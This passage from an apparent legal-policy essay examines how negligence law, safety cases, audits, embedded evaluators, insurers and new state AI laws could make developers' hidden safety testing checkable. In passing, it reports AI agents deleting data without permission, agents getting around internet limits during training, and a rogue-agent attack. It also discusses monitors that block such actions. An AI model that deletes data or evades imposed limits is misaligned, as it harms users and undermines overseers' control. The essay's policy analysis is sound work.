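| Effort to draw out bad behaviour | A test plan fixed in advance, and an outsider's attempt to find failures the developer missed | Whether a more inventive tester would have found more |
| Follow-up of odd results | A dated list of every flagged result, with who closed it and why | Whether the explanation was right |
| General robustness work | Scores on attacks the developer had never seen | How the model would resist attacks nobody has invented |
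| Training choices | Dated notes of the options considered, and a saved copy of the model before each major stage | Whether a better option existed |
| Research into unknown failures | Dated notes of what researchers looked for and how | Whether they looked in promising places |

### Registered test plans and tamper-evident records

Medical researchers generally register a clinical trial before it starts and say which outcome they will measure. An AI developer could register its propensity tests in the same way, listing the scenarios, the number of runs, the pass mark and what it would do if the model failed. A court could then compare the plan with the run logs.

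Registration also makes it harder to repeat a test until the model passes. Suppose a model deletes files without permission once in 1,000 runs on average. A test of 1,000 runs then has a 37% chance of showing no deletions. If the developer quietly runs the whole test five times and publishes the best result, the chance of getting at least one clean result rises to 90%. A plan that commits the developer to reporting every run would rule this out.

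Medicine offers some evidence that this matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Trial registration became standard around then and may explain much of the fall, though other research practices changed too.

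Registering a plan takes some staff time and limits flexibility somewhat, because testers often learn from early results what to try next. The developer can keep the plan secret by giving an outsider only a digital fingerprint of it and producing the plan itself only if someone sues. It can do the same for run logs, training settings and saved models. The fingerprints cost almost nothing to make, but storing the transcripts and models costs more.

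Like the hash chains that protect agents' logs, fingerprints can't reveal a test run that the developer never logged, but computing bills might. If the logs account for 10,000 hours of chip time and the cloud provider charged for 50,000, the developer would need to explain the other 40,000. Registration also doesn't ensure that a test plan is demanding. A developer could register 30 stock scenarios that it expects its model to pass, follow the plan exactly and learn almost nothing.

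### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that an agent will delete live data without permission at most once in a million tasks. Tests might show that the model attempts such a deletion once in 10,000 tasks, and that a real-time monitor blocks 99 of every 100 attempts. These figures support the claim, provided the model and the monitor behave in real use as they did in the tests.

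Safety cases could help with causation, which the other instruments barely address. If the monitor was off on the day of the accident, the plaintiff could cite the developer's own estimate that it would block 99% of deletions. The safety case would also record how much risk the developer thought acceptable, which would give the jury a starting point for deciding how much care the developer owed.

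Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. But a safety case can be a mere formality. In 2006, not long after engineers had completed a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI developer that had already decided to release a model could likewise write its safety case on the assumption that the model was safe.

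Writing a good safety case takes months of skilled work and may delay a release. OpenAI has proposed safety cases before frontier training. At that stage there is no finished model to test, so the argument would have to rest mainly on containment, monitoring and rules for stopping a run. Those precautions would have been relevant in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents began getting around their internet limits during training.

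### Independent audits

An auditor can check how much care a developer took without reading everything. Suppose the developer's testers flagged 2,000 odd results and properly investigated 90% of them. An auditor who picks 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one that nobody investigated properly. The check proves very little if the developer picks the 30. The auditor would also need to sample raw transcripts, since a list of flagged results omits whatever the testers failed to notice.

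To be audited, a company has to pay fees, give up some of its engineers' time and share secrets. The auditor also has a reason to please the company that pays it. Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied this problem in a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

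### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator who reads transcripts as they appear and talks to the testers could give evidence about things that documents rarely record, such as whether the testers kept looking for problems after a clean result. The main drawbacks are the time evaluators must spend and the risk that secrets leak.

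The terms of access matter more than the evaluator's presence. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or training, which a negligence plaintiff would most want to know about. A company could also hold its difficult discussions without the evaluators. Evaluators who stay for years may come to see things as the company does. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each inspector it stations at a power plant can stay there.

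Anthropic had already published terms that could be used to judge these pledges. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) summarises a framework that the company proposed in June as a legal requirement. Evaluators would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish a review saying whether they disagreed with the company's main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. They would have to protect confidential information but would generally be free to criticise the company's conduct. A court would find such published criticism far more useful than proof that the company had given evaluators office space.

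### Technical standards

Standards can set how much care was due. For any agent that can delete customer data, a standard might require 30,000 test runs in scenarios the developer has not seen before. Experts would take a long time to agree on such a figure, and newer models could soon make it obsolete. Developers may also train their models to pass a fixed test, so a good standard would require an outsider to write new scenarios for each release.

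Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a state registry of AI auditors, arguing that the field lacks objective standards and that a registry would encourage inconsistent or questionable audits. This is a fair objection to relying on an auditor's overall verdict, but it matters less when the auditor reports a plain fact, such as how many flagged results nobody followed up.

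### What state law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. If a developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so a plaintiff can see when the developer weakened it.

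A published framework gives a court a standard to check against, but the developer decides how specific to make it. A promise to run 30,000 trials is easy to break, so a cautious lawyer has reason to prefer a promise to test "appropriately", which is almost impossible to break. Under the act, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations (Governor of California, 2025), which gives the lawyer another reason to keep the promise vague. The act also protects whistleblowers, who may be the best source of evidence on how hard the testers tried.

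The larger limitation is that SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A framework could satisfy the act without mentioning deleted databases or unauthorised purchases. California courts can presume carelessness when a defendant breaks a statute designed to prevent the type of harm that occurred, but someone who suffered an ordinary loss would struggle to rely on SB 53 this way. The act also doesn't require a release report for a model that the developer uses only internally, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The developer must instead send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

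New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that recent amendments aligned it with California's SB 53 and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, requires frameworks to describe the developer's methods "in detail", a phrase that SB 53 doesn't include. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

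Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, says auditors must check whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. Such an audit could expose a company that ignores its own rules, but a company with undemanding rules could pass easily. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the state may accept compliance with equivalent federal requirements, including audit requirements, in place of its own.

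Under California's SB 813, a state agency will designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations, using criteria due by January 2028, but nobody has to hire one. A companion act, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits compliance with state law on AI to register from 2029. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from seeking a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred such jobs for a year afterwards. Both acts let the audited company pay the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

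AB 1405 could produce unusually good evidence for plaintiffs. The auditor must report any material gaps in the access it received, say whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. The report could therefore identify a precaution the company failed to take, which is what lawyers discouraged investigators from writing down after data breaches. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. But a developer that fears this evidence may avoid an audit unless another law requires one.

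| Law | Effect on a civil suit | Who can see the results |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The sections creating these duties give compliant developers no defence | The public sees frameworks and release reports, but not incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | No new right to sue, but existing claims survive | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | No new right to sue | The public should see audit summaries |
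| California SB 813 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive, and missing a standard does not create liability by itself | The agency and legislature receive the verifiers' methods, but the act does not require publication of audit results |
| California AB 1405 | It sets no separate liability rule | The audited company receives the report |

California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but the exemption alone does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's copy in discovery. Both states also require developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, which is longer than the time limit most plaintiffs face for negligence suits. Carahsoft confirms that only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois act.

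Around 1 October 2026, a bipartisan group of US senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Its effect on hidden safety work would depend on whether a victim had to prove carelessness.

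### Safe harbours

SB 813 began as a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version made certification a defence to claims for injury or property damage. A later version created only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could disprove. Under the enacted version, the fact that an audit took place is only relevant evidence.

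In the earlier example, precaution V is a permission limit that courts always check, and precaution U is hidden testing that costs $2 million a year and prevents $8 million of harm. Suppose a checklist captures a quarter of U, costs $500,000 and prevents $2 million of harm, and courts always notice if a developer skips it. The table shows the developer's cheapest choice and the yearly total of precaution costs and remaining harm, depending on how often courts would detect incomplete hidden testing.

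| Legal effect of the checklist | 10% detection | 15% detection |
|---|---|---|
| There is no checklist | V only: $16 million | V and all of U: $10 million |
| Compliance is a complete defence | V and the checklist: $14.5 million | V and the checklist: $14.5 million |
| Compliance is only evidence | V and the checklist: $14.5 million | V and all of U: $10 million |

Making compliance a complete defence helps when courts are bad at detecting thin testing, but it does harm when they detect it often enough that the developer would otherwise do all of U. Treating compliance as evidence avoids that harm as long as judges keep investigating beyond the checklist. A developer that has completed the checklist has reason to do the rest of U only if it expects courts to detect thin testing more than 11.5% of the time. If judges gave audits so much credit that the detection rate fell from 15% to 10%,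 the developer would stop at the checklist.

This could happen under SB 813, because the clause refers to whether an auditor performed an audit, not to what the auditor found. In discrimination cases, judges often credited employers for policies without examining them. A judge hearing a case against an AI developer should therefore ask for the audit report before giving the audit any weight.

### Insurers as monitors

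Insurers can inspect a company before an accident and charge it more if they find problems. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, built its business on sending engineers to examine the boilers it insured. A company insuring AI developers could sample their test records each year, ask for new tests or refuse cover. The developer would pay for this through its premium. It could also try to satisfy the insurer with the same polished reports it would show a court.

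Even an insurer that sees every precaution will give discounts only for those that reduce the damages it expects to pay. Under strict liability, as in the earlier example, the discount for U would easily cover its cost. Under negligence with a 10% chance of detection, leaving out U adds only $1.5 million to the insurer's expected damages, so the insurer would not offer a discount large enough to cover U's $2 million cost, and the developer would skip it. Compulsory insurance therefore encourages hidden work much better under strict liability than under negligence.

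Policies also cap payouts, so an insurer that will pay at most $500 million has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. And insurers may have their own reasons to limit the evidence. In the data-breach insurance market, for example, they often recommend lawyers who discourage written reports.

### Whether better records are enough

One response to hidden care is to keep the negligence rule and improve the evidence. In the safe-harbour example, raising detection from 10% to 15% is enough to make the developer do all of U. Yao's required logs and Htin's documented risk management are examples of this approach.

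The opposing worry is that developers will do whatever auditors check and neglect the rest. The team of twelve engineers described earlier prevented less harm after four of them moved from testing to work on permission limits and records. People who share this worry may prefer strict liability, compulsory insurance or direct regulation.

The worry that developers will do only the work that counts is most serious for fixed checklists. If an auditor samples at random and brings new test scenarios, the developer cannot easily tell which work will count, so it has more reason to do all of it well. But even the best auditor will struggle to judge whether researchers looked for unknown failures in the right places. Strict liability gives developers a better incentive to do that research, if victims can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay for it.

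Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for tort suits against AI developers, yet he concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". It discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and he argues that no change to the liability rules would adequately solve this problem. He wants regulation that empowers the government or credibly neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks properly.

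The new state laws make hidden safety work only partly checkable before harm, since they rely heavily on frameworks that developers write for themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules in June 2026. Qualified outsiders would have to test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse a release. Courts would still have to handle most accidents like the PocketOS deletion.

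A regulator would have as much trouble as a jury deciding how much testing is enough, but it can act before a release and does not have to link a particular injury to a missing test. If it learns that a developer stopped at 300 test runs, it can require 3,000 without proving that the other 2,700 would have prevented anyone from losing files.
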